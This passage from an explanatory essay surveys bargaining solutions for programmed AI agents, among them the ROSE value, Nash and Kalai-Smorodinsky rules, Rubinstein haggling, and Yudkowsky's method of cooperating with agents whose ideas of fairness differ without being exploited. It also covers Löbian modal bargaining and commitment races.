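Vendor 2 would have made $100 without a deal, so the ROSE value gives it only $20 of the $280 that cooperation adds. The CoCo value gives it half of the $280. The ROSE value's resistance to threats can therefore cost an agent money even when nobody is threatening it.

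### The ROSE point for the three plans

Without side payments, the agents can use an imaginary currency, whose exchange rate must match the rate at which they can trade payoffs at the resulting outcome. Between the middle plan and A's favourite, each unit B gains reduces A's payoff by 1.5. If A goes first, it claims its maximum of 100, and B gets 0. If B goes first, it claims its maximum of 50, which reduces A's payoff by 75, to 25. The average is (62.5, 25), which is on that part of the frontier. The exchange rates elsewhere on the frontier give no consistent answer, so this is the only ROSE point.

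Diffractor notes that the ROSE value can also be derived from Yudkowsky's rule for limiting what an opponent gets.

In effect, Nash's rule measures each agent's gain over its fallback, while the ROSE point measures each agent's loss from its maximum. A's threat to lower B's fallback to −40 changes neither maximum, so the outcome stays at (62.5, 25). An agent's fallback matters only if it limits how much the other agent can claim. For example, if B had another project worth 10, A could claim at most 85, and the ROSE point would be (55, 30). A could then gain 7.5 by threatening to ruin that project, but a worse threat would gain it nothing more.

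When A is harmless, this protection leaves B worse off, since its 25 is less than it would get from the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rules. B does better at the ROSE point than under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions once A can threaten more than 16.7 units of harm, and better than under the egalitarian solution once A can threaten more than 37.5. If the agents can pay each other, the ROSE value is (75, 25) even though the total is the same for both, because B can never claim more than the 50 that its own favourite plan is worth.

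### Where threat resistance runs out

The threat-resistance axiom covers only harm that affects every option equally. Suppose vendor 1 could cut vendor 2's earnings by 50 wherever it went. Vendor 2 would still earn 20 more at the beach than at the airport, so vendor 1 would still have to pay it 20 to move and would gain nothing from the threat. But if vendor 1 can ruin vendor 2's sales only at the beach, vendor 2 will go to the airport without being paid, and the ROSE value changes from (560, 120) to (570, 110).

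Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats like this still benefit the threatener. But the gain is proportional to what the threatener can extract, and more severe sabotage would not gain vendor 1 anything more. In later comments, Diffractor described a successor to ROSE that provably avoids the problem, but said a lot of work remained.

There can also be several ROSE points. If the middle plan were worth (80, 40), there would be three: (50, 43.8), (80, 40) and (87.5, 25). B would argue for the first and A for the last. Diffractor calls this a big issue and suggests bargaining again over which point to choose. The agents could first agree that each will get at least its worst ROSE payoff, here (50, 25). With this as the new fallback, the ROSE points run only from (68.8, 41.4) to (82.8, 34.4), and further rounds narrow the range towards (80, 40). Diffractor expects this method to work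 generally but has not proved it. The uniqueness proof also covers only the one-sided case. Diffractor thinks a similar proof is possible when both sides can act, but finds the necessary axioms less obvious.

Other researchers have tried to make threats less harmful instead of less profitable. Surrogate goals are meant to redirect threats toward something an agent's principal doesn't really care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies them to language models.

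### Tossing a coin for dictator

The agents could also toss a fair coin and let the winner choose any plan. In the three-plan example, this is worth (50, 25) on average. Neither agent gains by lying, because each only has to name its favourite plan. A's threat makes no difference either, because if A wins the toss, it chooses the plan worth (100, 0) and has no reason to push B down to −40.

Diffractor proposes a practical test of whether an agreement is at least as good for both sides as the coin toss. Every ROSE point passes this test. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions guarantee each agent only half of its largest possible gain over the fallback, so A's threat lowers B's guaranteed payoff from 25 to 5.

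Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's can fail the test even without threats. If B's favourite plan is unavailable, B would choose the middle plan after winning the toss, so the toss is worth 70 to A and 20 to B. Nash's rule gives A only 50 and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A 62.5, while the ROSE point matches the toss exactly. B might object that A shouldn't get more just because B's favourite remaining plan is also good for A.

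*Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) uses the coin toss itself as the fallback. In this version, if the winner has several equally good favourites, it must pick the one that is best for the loser. Neither agent will accept less than the toss is worth to it, so they can rule out every outcome that gives A less than 50 or B less than 25. They then imagine another toss to decide who chooses from the remaining outcomes. A would choose (62.5, 25) and B would choose (50, 33.3), which average to (56.3, 29.2). This is on the frontier, so the process stops. Soileau proves that the process always converges to a single outcome. When the middle plan is worth (80, 40), the process follows the same steps as Diffractor's repeated bargaining and also approaches (80, 40).

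| Solution | No threat | B's fallback cut to −40 | At least as good as the coin toss for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 33.3) | (80, 13.3) | Only without the threat |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (57.1, 28.6) | (68.1, 21.3) | Only without the threat |
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | (64, 24) | No |
| Utilitarian | (100, 0) | (100, 0) | No |
| ROSE | (62.5, 25) | (62.5, 25) | Yes |
| Soileau | (56.3, 29.2) | (56.3, 29.2) | Yes |

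*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* proposes another minimum standard, based on modeling a long conflict as a random walk from the disagreement point. In its example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution meets this standard for both players but the Nash solution doesn't, so one player would have reason to challenge the Nash solution in court. But because the walk starts at the disagreement point, a threat that moves that point can also shift the standard.

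The coin toss avoids that problem only if the agents would really toss the coin when talks fail. The designers could write this commitment into their programs, and each program could check that the other contains it. But A's designer, who can get 80 under Nash's rule by threatening B, would have to agree to a fallback worth 50.

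## Do models of haggling and learning single out one division?

Every rule so far rests on axioms that one of the designers could reasonably reject. Economists also defend a division by writing down a bargaining procedure and working out what purely selfish players would agree to. Nash proposed this in 1953, starting a line of research called the Nash program. If every plausible procedure led to the same division, designers could expect that division whether or not they thought it fair.

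### Taking turns to make offers

In the best-known procedure, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1. The other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal. The number of rounds is unlimited, but each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by δ, a number slightly below 1. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) considers only equilibria in which no player relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out.

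Let x be the share that a player gets when it proposes. A player who refuses an offer proposes in the next round and gets x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. It keeps x = 1 − δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6 percent, the other player gets 47.4 percent, and they agree immediately.

This calculation assumes that a proposer always gets the same share, which Avner Shaked and John Sutton proved must be true. Let M be the most and m the least that a proposer gets in any equilibrium. The responder accepts anything above δM, so m is at least 1 − δM. It refuses anything below δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Then M − m is at most δ(M − m), which is possible only if M = m.

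In the three-plan example, suppose each round of delay reduces both agents' payoffs by 10 percent. A proposes (52.6, 31.6), and B would propose (47.4, 35.1) on its turn. Each proposal gives the responder 90 percent of what it would get by proposing next. Moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's payoff by 0.9 and divides B's by 0.9, so the product of the payoffs is the same for both proposals, about 1,662. *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) explains that the two proposals approach each other as the loss from delay shrinks. Because their products stay equal, they can meet only where the product is largest, which is the Nash solution, (50, 33.3).

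Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, reach the same limit when the pressure to agree comes from a small risk that talks will break down rather than from impatience.

If the players have different discount factors, δ₁ for the first proposer and δ₂ for the other player, the first proposer's share of a fixed sum becomes (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). With Vartiainen's discount rates of 1 and 2 percent, the more patient player gets 67 percent if it proposes first, close to its weight of two thirds in the weighted Nash solution.

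In this haggling model, an outside offer changes the outcome only if it is worth more than the player expects from the talks. Suppose A could leave for another project worth 45. When the players lose little by waiting, the outcome stays at (50, 33.3), because A expects 50 from the talks and would never leave. Nash's rule would give (72.5, 18.3) if the other project were treated as the disagreement point. If the project were worth 60, B would have to match it, and the haggling outcome would be (60, 26.7). But Shaked found that several outcomes are possible if a player can leave right after the other side refuses an offer, as in a deal made by telephone.

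Other small changes to the model also change the division. If each round costs the players fixed sums instead of percentages, the player with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of the surplus, even if the difference is tiny. If the costs are equal, many divisions are possible and agreement may be delayed. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both players commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. In the limit, this exactly reverses Rubinstein's split, so the second player gets the larger share.

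### Making one demand each

Nash's own procedure, the demand game, has a single round in which each player names a payoff. If the two payoffs are achievable together, the players get them. Otherwise, they get their disagreement payoffs. As with programs, every point on the Pareto frontier is an equilibrium, and so is a deadlock in which both players demand everything.

Nash narrowed this down by making the players slightly unsure where the frontier is, so that asking for more risks ending with no agreement. Suppose A demands 70 and B demands 20. If B asks for 1 percent more, the demands overshoot the frontier by less than half as much as if A asks for 1 percent more. B therefore takes a smaller risk for the same proportional gain, so either B should ask for more or A should ask for less. The risks are equal at (50, 33.3), which is the Nash solution. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium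 with some chance of agreement approaches that solution.

A different kind of imperfection leads to a different division. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated bargaining as a matter of tactics, especially committing oneself to a favourable position. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, turns this into a model in which the players make simultaneous demands. If the demands clash, each player either sticks to its demand or backs down. A player that backs down suffers a penalty that grows with the size of its concession, such as voters' anger at a politician or a union official's risk of losing the job. If both stick to their demands, they lose some time and make new ones.

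For example, suppose each round of delay shrinks both players' payoffs by 10 percent, a player who backs down loses the amount conceded plus an equal penalty, and the players expect to split 100 as 90 to 10. Player 2 can do better by demanding 12. If it backed down to 10, it would keep 8 after the penalty, less than the 9 that waiting a round for the usual split is worth, so it holds out. Player 1 would keep 86 by backing down to 88 and 81 by waiting, so it backs down, and the 90–10 split can't last.

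Dutta shows that with these costs, player 1's share must be between one third and two thirds. If backing down costs ten times the amount conceded, the range narrows to between 47.6 and 52.4 percent. This assumes that the players know each other well enough to avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both. As the costs grow, the range shrinks to a single division, in which the ratio of the players' payoffs depends on their patience and their relative costs of backing down. If they are equally patient and have equal costs, the result is the egalitarian solution.

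In one of Dutta's examples, two such players divide 100 chips that are worth 3 dollars each to player 1 and 1 dollar each to player 2. The model gives player 1 25 of the chips, so that both players get 75 dollars, whereas Nash's rule gives each player 50 chips. A model of selfish play can't easily produce equal gains, because doubling one player's utilities changes the egalitarian solution but not the player's behaviour. Dutta avoids this problem by adding a cost of backing down that doesn't grow when the utilities are doubled and so serves as a common scale.

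### Bargaining over the rule

The players could also argue about the rule instead of the outcome. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) models this argument.

1. Each player names a bargaining solution and demands the payoff that it would get under that solution.
2. If the two demands are achievable together, the players have a deal.
3. If not, they discard every outcome that gives either player more than it demanded.
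4. They apply the solutions again to the outcomes that remain, and repeat.

Suppose A names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B names the Nash solution. A demands 57.1 and B demands 33.3, which can't both be met. They discard every outcome that gives either agent more than it demanded, apply their solutions to what remains, and repeat. A's demand falls to 53.3, then 51.6, and so on towards 50. B's demand stays at 33.3, because discarding outcomes that the Nash solution didn't choose doesn't change its result. So A gains nothing by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead of Nash's. If both had named the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B would have got 28.6 and could have gained by switching to Nash's.

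Van Damme proves that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. The players may name only solutions that are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, and that favour a player whose opponent becomes more averse to risk. These conditions exclude the egalitarian solution. If B could name it while A named Nash's, B would demand 40 and A would demand 50. Discarding outcomes changes neither solution's division, so the demands would never become compatible. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, also singles out the Nash solution, using a different game in which the players may name any solution.

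However, which solution wins depends on how the players narrow their disagreement. Suppose they keep all the outcomes and instead raise each player's disagreement payoff to the lower of the two payoffs proposed for that player. If A again names the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B names Nash's, the new disagreement point is (50, 28.6). Both rules then choose (53.6, 31.0), so this time A gains by naming the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's procedure can be inefficient and repaired it without changing his conclusions, but Naeve-Steinweg (2002) gave procedures that support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

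An older procedure, published by Hervé Moulin in 1984, also leads to that solution. Serrano describes it as bidding for "fractions of dictatorship". Each agent bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other agent refuses, that agent makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with the probability that the winner bid, and otherwise there is no deal. A high bid wins the right to propose but makes refusal more attractive. In the three-plan example, both agents bid four sevenths. Whichever agent proposes then has to give the other four sevenths of that other agent's maximum, so the outcome is (57.1, 28.6).

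### Conventions and norms

A division could also emerge from many encounters without anyone working out an equilibrium. In a 1993 model by the economist Peyton Young, members of two groups meet in random pairs and play Nash's demand game. Each player looks at a sample of the other group's past demands and usually makes the best reply to it, but occasionally makes a mistake. If mistakes are rare and both groups take equally large samples, the population eventually spends nearly all its time close to the Nash solution.

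Suppose the convention is (70, 20) and a few members of A's group mistakenly demand 1.5 more, which would leave B with 19. B does better to accept 19 once it expects this demand more than 5 percent of the time. But if members of B's group mistakenly demand 1 more, A does better to give in once it expects that demand more than about 2 percent of the time, so it takes fewer mistakes to shift the convention in B's favour than in A's. At (50, 33.3), both thresholds are 3 percent. A group that looks at more of the record gets better terms, which could favour firms with access to more data.

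In 1998 Young studied a version in which the players get nothing unless they name exactly the same terms. A group that switches must give up its old terms entirely, and it is most tempted to switch to its favourite plan. At the Nash solution, A switches if it expects B to name A's favourite plan more than a third of the time, whereas B holds out until it expects A to name B's favourite 40 percent of the time. At the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both thresholds are about 36 percent, and no other division raises the lower of the two above that. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is therefore the most stable convention in this version.

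The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf studied inductive learners, who use experience to predict what others will demand and then make the best reply. They can learn various conventions but tend towards the egalitarian solution. Since their behaviour doesn't depend on the units of utility, this tendency must come partly from the bargaining problems he chose or from what the learners expect at the start.

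Tatur, in *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*, asks which division would be cheapest for a society to enforce. Suppose two people are making something that will be worth a dollar once finished, and either can steal it unfinished and sell it for 60 cents. Neither will steal if each person's agreed share plus the penalty for theft is at least 60 cents. An even split needs a penalty of only 10 cents, while an 80–20 split needs a penalty of 40 cents.

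Other penalties make different norms the easiest to sustain. If anyone who grabs more than their share faces a fixed risk of getting nothing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution needs the smallest risk. In the three-plan example, a 43 percent risk would be enough to sustain it, compared with 50 percent for the Nash solution and 60 percent for the middle plan. If the risk starts at zero and grows with the size of the grab, the Nash solution is the easiest to sustain.

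### Programs that get only one chance

Rubinstein's result depends on the players being unable to commit. If player 1 could commit to holding out for some share, player 2 could do no better than take the rest, and there would again be many equilibria. Binmore and colleagues set this aside because, like Schelling, they doubt that people can often make such commitments. But a program submitted once is such a commitment, and the other side can verify it.

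AI agents could haggle in real time instead, but they might do it too fast for the model to single out one division. If the players have to divide a dollar into whole cents and a round of delay reduces the dollar's value by less than 1 percent, every division is an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues judge that money is usually divisible enough to avoid this problem. But software that exchanges offers in milliseconds loses almost nothing by waiting a round, so it might need units far smaller than a cent.

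The demand game is a closer match because it has one round and binding demands. Designers may also be slightly unsure what a project will yield. But Nash's argument works only if demands can't adjust. If the programs find out where the frontier is before they act, they can reduce demands that turn out to be slightly too high, so asking for more carries little risk. The designers would also need a rule for how much each side's demand should fall. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) derives the Nash solution from a single choice by each player, but it adopts three axioms about what the players believe about each other. Designers who disagree about fairness may not accept those axioms either.

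The designers could have their programs simulate a long negotiation, but they would first have to choose a bargaining procedure, and that choice can determine the division. In an extreme case that Serrano describes, the procedure carries out a given solution if everyone names it and imposes a bad outcome otherwise. Such a procedure works for any solution, so it gives no reason to prefer one. A program works the same way if it accepts only one deal and refuses all others.

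A history would be easier to supply. Firms could publish the deals their agents make, and new designers could copy what has worked. Young's models then suggest that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would last longest if programs have to name exactly the same terms, and the Nash solution if they only need compatible demands. These predictions are about the very long run, and they assume that conventions change through random mistakes, not because a designer sets out to change them. A convention also helps only agents that share it, and firms that deal mostly within separate groups could end up with different ones.

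## What should an agent do when the other has a different idea of fairness?

Suppose A's designer builds in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives (57.1, 28.6), and B's designer builds in the egalitarian solution, which gives (40, 40). If both agents insist on their own solution, there is no project and each gets 0. If A's agent gives way whenever it meets a different idea of fairness, other designers will soon adopt ideas that favour them even more than equal gains. Splitting the difference has the same flaw, because an agent that moves its claim 10 units in its own favour moves the deal by 5. A's designer needs a response that saves most of the surplus without rewarding the other side for disagreeing.

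### Accepting less only if the other side gets less too

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) proposed one response in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, written after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The first agent thinks both should cooperate in every round.

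| Outcome | First agent gets | Second agent gets | First agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 12 | 12 | Fair |
| Second agent defects once, first never does | 9 | 14 | Refuse |
| An inefficient compromise | 10 | 11 | Accept |
| Both defect in every round | 8 | 8 | Fallback |

The first agent would get more from (9, 14) than from the fallback, and (9, 14) is on the Pareto frontier. Yudkowsky still considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse it, because opponents who read in the agent's code that it accepts (9, 14) will never offer it anything better.

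Now suppose the second agent sincerely believes that (11, 13) is fair. (The 13 is slightly too high, since with these payoffs the second agent can get at most about 12.7 when the first gets 11.) If the first agent accepted (11, 13), every opponent would have a reason to hold that belief. The first agent can accept (10, 11) without creating that incentive, because the second agent could have had 12 by agreeing with it about fairness. Similarly, the second agent can accept (10, 11) because it leaves the first agent with less than the 11 it could have had by agreeing with the second. Each thinks the other is unreasonable, but neither has rewarded the other for it, and both get more than 8.

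An agent may accept less than it would get at its own fair point, but only if the other side also gets less than it would at that point. Yudkowsky similarly adds that, when bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than the fallback only if its opponent does too, which rules out paying a blackmailer.

The rule takes the fair point as given, from what Yudkowsky calls a "magical" definition of fairness, so a designer can combine it with any bargaining solution. But the designer has to know what else the opponent could do. For example, a seller might respond to a buyer who insists on a low price by supplying only half as many paperclips. This doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

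### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split of 10 dollars and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who refuses anything below 5 dollars gives proposers a reason to offer 5, but gets nothing whenever someone offers 4.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a gentler response from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. A responder who considers an even split fair accepts an offer of 4 dollars with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer, who has asked for 6, then expects just under 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars, slightly less than a fair offer would have earned. The responder expects about 3.33 dollars instead of nothing. If the offer is 1 dollar, the proposer is asking for 9, so the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/9.

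This is the 2013 rule with a random refusal instead of an inefficient compromise. On average, the proposer never gets more than the responder thinks fair. A reader suggested a simpler policy, accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. That also makes 5 dollars the proposer's best offer, but the responder would accept 4 dollars only 40 percent of the time and 1 dollar only 10 percent, so many more deals would fail.

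The same method works in Chicken. Suppose a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a fair outcome is worth 2 to each. If one driver is committed to going straight, the other should swerve 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the fair outcome.

Random refusal stops working if the proposer can try again. A proposer could ask for 9 dollars, which the responder accepts about half the time, and offer an even split after a refusal, for an average of about 7 dollars. The responder could refuse every first offer from anyone who might make another, but would struggle with proposers who return for honest reasons, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought. This problem doesn't arise when designers submit their programs only once, because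 no second offer is possible.

### What disagreement costs in the three-plan example

If A applies the rule with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its fair point, A won't let B have more than 28.6. If B applies the rule with the egalitarian solution, B won't let A have more than 40. The best outcome that respects both caps is (40, 28.6).

The agents can reach this outcome by carrying out the middle plan with probability 25/35, carrying out A's favourite with probability 4/35, and abandoning the project with probability 6/35, or about 17 percent. Compared with the egalitarian solution, B loses 11.4 and A loses nothing. Compared with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A loses 17.1 and B loses nothing. Each agent gets roughly 70 percent of what it thought it deserved.

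The loss depends on how far apart the fair points are. In the next table, B always treats the egalitarian solution as fair, while A's rule varies. The third rule is ROSE, the threat-resistant rule.

| A's rule | A's fair point | Outcome under both caps | Chance of abandoning the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 33.3) | (40, 33.3) | 10% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (57.1, 28.6) | (40, 28.6) | 17% |
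| ROSE | (62.5, 25) | (40, 25) | 22.5% |
| Utilitarian | (100, 0) | (40, 0) | 60% |

A gets 40 in every row, so its designer gains nothing by choosing a more self-serving rule. Such a rule only reduces what B gets. In the last row, B gets no more than it would without a deal, so it has no reason to take part.

The losses are tolerable when each side's idea of fairness is one of the standard compromises, but severe when one side's view is extreme. A reader of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* worried that real negotiations involve so many dimensions that ideas of fairness could differ widely, making the rule almost as wasteful as never giving in. Agents could reduce the waste by revising their ideas of fairness towards their opponents' after repeated refusals, but this would give opponents a reason to hold out, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

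### Flat caps and sloping penalties

The caps in the table are flat, meaning A's limit on B stays the same however little A gets. Stuart Armstrong proposed this version in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. In the four-round example it gives (11, 12), which is better for both agents than (10, 11). Armstrong argued that nothing can improve on it as long as neither agent may get more than the other thinks fair.

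Yudkowsky meant something stricter. An agent lists a series of outcomes, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), in which both it and its opponent get less at each step. The agent stops well before the fallback if the terms become too skewed. Its opponent does the same, starting from its own fair point, and they should meet somewhere in between.

To see the difference, suppose A lowers its cap on B by 0.1 for every unit that A falls short of 57.1, and B lowers its cap on A by 0.1 for every unit that B falls short of 40. The outcome solves

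y = 28.6 − 0.1(57.1 − x) and x = 40 − 0.1(40 − y),

which gives about (38.7, 26.7). The chance of abandoning the project rises from 17 to 21 percent. In return, the agents have a small reason to be moderate. If A adopted the Nash solution as its fair point, its payoff would rise to 39.2. If it adopted the ROSE point, its payoff would fall to 38.3. With flat caps it gets 40 in all three cases.

The argument for a slope is that A's indifference is poor protection for B. Under flat caps, A decides how much B gets and loses nothing by being harsh. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff but break ties in whatever way hurts the other side most. A pirate in A's position would declare that B deserves nothing and still collect its 40. Even a tiny penalty for harshness would deter a pirate, because it puts its own payoff first.

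Another comment concerns a population in which a few agents are easy to exploit. Suppose one responder in twenty always accepts 4 dollars out of 10, while the rest accept it with a probability just under 5/6. A proposer who asks for 6 dollars then gets about 5.05 on average, which is better than asking for 5. To make asking for 6 the worse choice, the other responders have to accept with a probability below about 82 percent instead of 83. If half of all responders were easy to exploit, the limit would be 67 percent. Deterring a proposer that faces unknown opponents therefore takes a real penalty, and this seems a stronger argument for a slope than the one about pirates.

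The argument against penalties is that each agent would do better to drop its own. If A dropped its penalty and kept a flat cap while B kept its slope, A's payoff would rise from 38.7 to 38.9, because B would get more and so would punish A less. B has the same incentive. One commenter concluded that penalties between highly intelligent agents with perfect access to each other's code should shrink towards zero, and called punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation. This argument assumes that the agents' ideas of fairness are already fixed, so that A's penalty can no longer influence which fair point B's designer chooses.

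A slope also needs an exchange rate between the two agents' payoffs, because it sets how many units B should lose for each unit that A falls short. With a flat cap, A only compares B's payoff with what B would get at A's fair point, so A needs no common scale beyond whatever it used to choose that point.

Flat caps have a further weakness if the agents keep talking. Armstrong pointed out that they could bargain over improvements to (40, 28.6), because it is inefficient. If they divide the remaining gains between (40, 40) and A's original fair point by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A ends up with 48.6 if it originally claimed the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but with 51.3 if it claimed the ROSE point, so A again gains by exaggerating. Armstrong accepted that blackmail was possible in such talks but replied that every system has this problem, since even an agent made dictator by a coin toss could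 offer to be kinder in exchange for a promise.

### Finding the compromise by proof

Two programs still have to find the compromise without an arbitrator. Modal bargaining agents do this through Löbian cooperation, the kind of mutual proof that lets two FairBots cooperate.

The agents consider a finite grid of outcomes. The graph of payoffs has a vertical line at each payoff that A gets from an efficient plan and a horizontal line at each payoff that B gets. The grid consists of the achievable points where these lines cross. If the lines went through only the three plans, the grid would be too coarse for A and B, since the best crossing that respects both caps would be (40, 0). Adding lines through A's fair point, at 57.1 and 28.6, helps.

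The programs must also try the outcomes in the same order. An outcome's level is the number of grid lines crossed to reach it from (0, 0), and the programs try higher levels first. All four frontier points on the grid are at level 3. Outcomes at the same level can come in any order, as long as both programs use the same one.

| Step | Outcome | Level | A accepts? | B accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
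| 1 | (100, 0) | 3 | Yes | No |
| 2 | (57.1, 28.6) | 3 | Yes | No |
| 3 | (40, 40) | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | (0, 50) | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5 | (57.1, 0) | 2 | Yes | No |
| 6 | (40, 28.6) | 2 | Yes | Yes |

At each step, if a program accepts that step's outcome, it searches for a proof that the other program will settle on it too. Otherwise, it skips the step. At step 6 both programs search, and by Löb's theorem they find the proof, so both settle on that outcome.

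Each step uses a stronger formal system than the last, because a proof that A's program will reach step 6 has to show that its searches at steps 1, 2 and 5 found nothing. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own searches fail, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The first system might be ordinary arithmetic, the second ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and so on. Both programs must use the same system for the same outcome. If A's program looks for agreement on (40, 28.6) at step 6 and B's looks for it at step 5, they can fail to agree and end up with nothing.

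The agents must therefore also coordinate on the order of outcomes. This is easy if they can communicate, because every order that respects the levels leads to the same deal. Without communication, each program could try one plausible order after another in ever stronger systems. If the two programs draw at random from lists that overlap, the chance that they never match falls exponentially with the number of attempts, though slowly. Another method drops the grid and goes through the outcomes by the product of the two payoffs, from largest to smallest. The programs then have to agree only on the largest product and the number of steps, and changing the units of utility doesn't affect the order.

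The problem is harder when both agents are generous. Suppose A considers the egalitarian solution fair and B considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair. A would let B have 40 and B would let A have 57.1, so both accept every outcome on the frontier between their fair points. The order then matters, and the agents can clash over it as any two flexible programs can.

They could avoid this if each also refused to take more than its own fair point gives it. But then they would settle on (40, 28.6) and waste as much as two agents that each favoured itself. At the extreme, two agents dividing a dollar would waste all of it if each thought the other deserved the whole dollar. It would be better for both to scale up their claims in proportion until they reach the frontier, at about (48.3, 34.5).

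### Fair sets

The caps used so far are simple limits. For more complicated ideas of fairness, *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives conditions under which any number of agents will always have at least one outcome that they all accept.

Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes where that player doesn't feel exploited. It may include outcomes where the player exploits others. The bargaining procedure picks an outcome that is efficient among those in every player's fair set.

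The main condition on a player's fair set is that, whatever the other players do, the player has some response that leaves it feeling unexploited. These responses must also form a convex set and vary without sudden gaps as the others change their behaviour. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every player's fair set.

In Garrabrant's main example, two players choose how often to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. If both always cooperate, each gets 1. But each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also applies a penalty, taking 0.1 off the other's limit for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. By symmetry both get the same payoff u, where

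u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u).

At the solution, each player cooperates about 77 percent of the time and gets about 0.77. Flat caps would have given each player 0.8.

Here the penalty gives a purely selfish designer only a weak reason to moderate a player's idea of fairness. If one player alone came to regard (1, 1) as fair and kept the same slope, its payoff would rise by about 0.02 and the other player's by about 0.21.

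Garrabrant's procedure doesn't always determine the division. Suppose the first player objects only when the second gets more than it does, and the second thinks an outcome is fair whenever it has cooperated. Then every outcome in which the second player cooperates is efficient and acceptable to both. The payoffs range from (1, 1) to (2, −1), with the first player's payoff listed first, and the procedure picks one of these outcomes arbitrarily.

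### Commitments made before anyone looks

All these methods reward moderation by responding to what the other side does. They deter the other side only if it knows about them in time and responds to them.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) criticizes the advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. The main criticism is that this advice solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents follow it, or if an agent's counterpart chooses its policy as the best response to the agent's policy. But, as with threats, the counterpart has the same reason as the agent not to adapt, and may unconditionally demand more.

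DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60 percent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they see that the two demands add up to 120 percent.

An agent that can read the other's code before choosing its own program might still prefer not to, as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a trusted server and Bob can read it before choosing his own. Alice can include a clause that demands more if Bob looked first, since someone who looks first probably intends to adapt. If Bob expects such a clause, he has to choose between looking, which avoids conflict but may get him a worse deal, and committing blindly, which risks conflict for a chance at a better one. He could commit blindly to a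 program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but Alice can also include a clause that demands more from such programs.

Agents that think alike might avoid this clash without inspecting each other, but DiGiovanni doubts that capability alone will make bargainers think alike. How well a bargaining method works depends on the other bargainers, so agents that have dealt with different opponents may learn different methods. Their past behaviour may also be a poor guide to how they will bargain now, because their beliefs will have changed and the earlier stakes may have been much lower.

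Yudkowsky's descending series has a more specific problem, which DiGiovanni illustrates with two AIs called Friendly and Clippy. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in an ordinary confrontation. If Clippy agrees to use the series, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may start with a more aggressive claim, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to claim more than it would have claimed without the series, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done in circumstances that never arose.

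Defenders of the rule reply that it doesn't matter when the other side committed. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends accepting an unfair demand with the same probability whether the opponent chose it just now or locked it in long ago. This limits the damage from a single rash commitment. If one agent has locked in a demand for 60 percent and the other considers an even split fair, they still reach a deal almost five times in six. Two agents that both follow the capping rule and sincerely think they deserve 60 percent get 40 percent each. They lose everything only when both have locked in 60 percent unconditionally.

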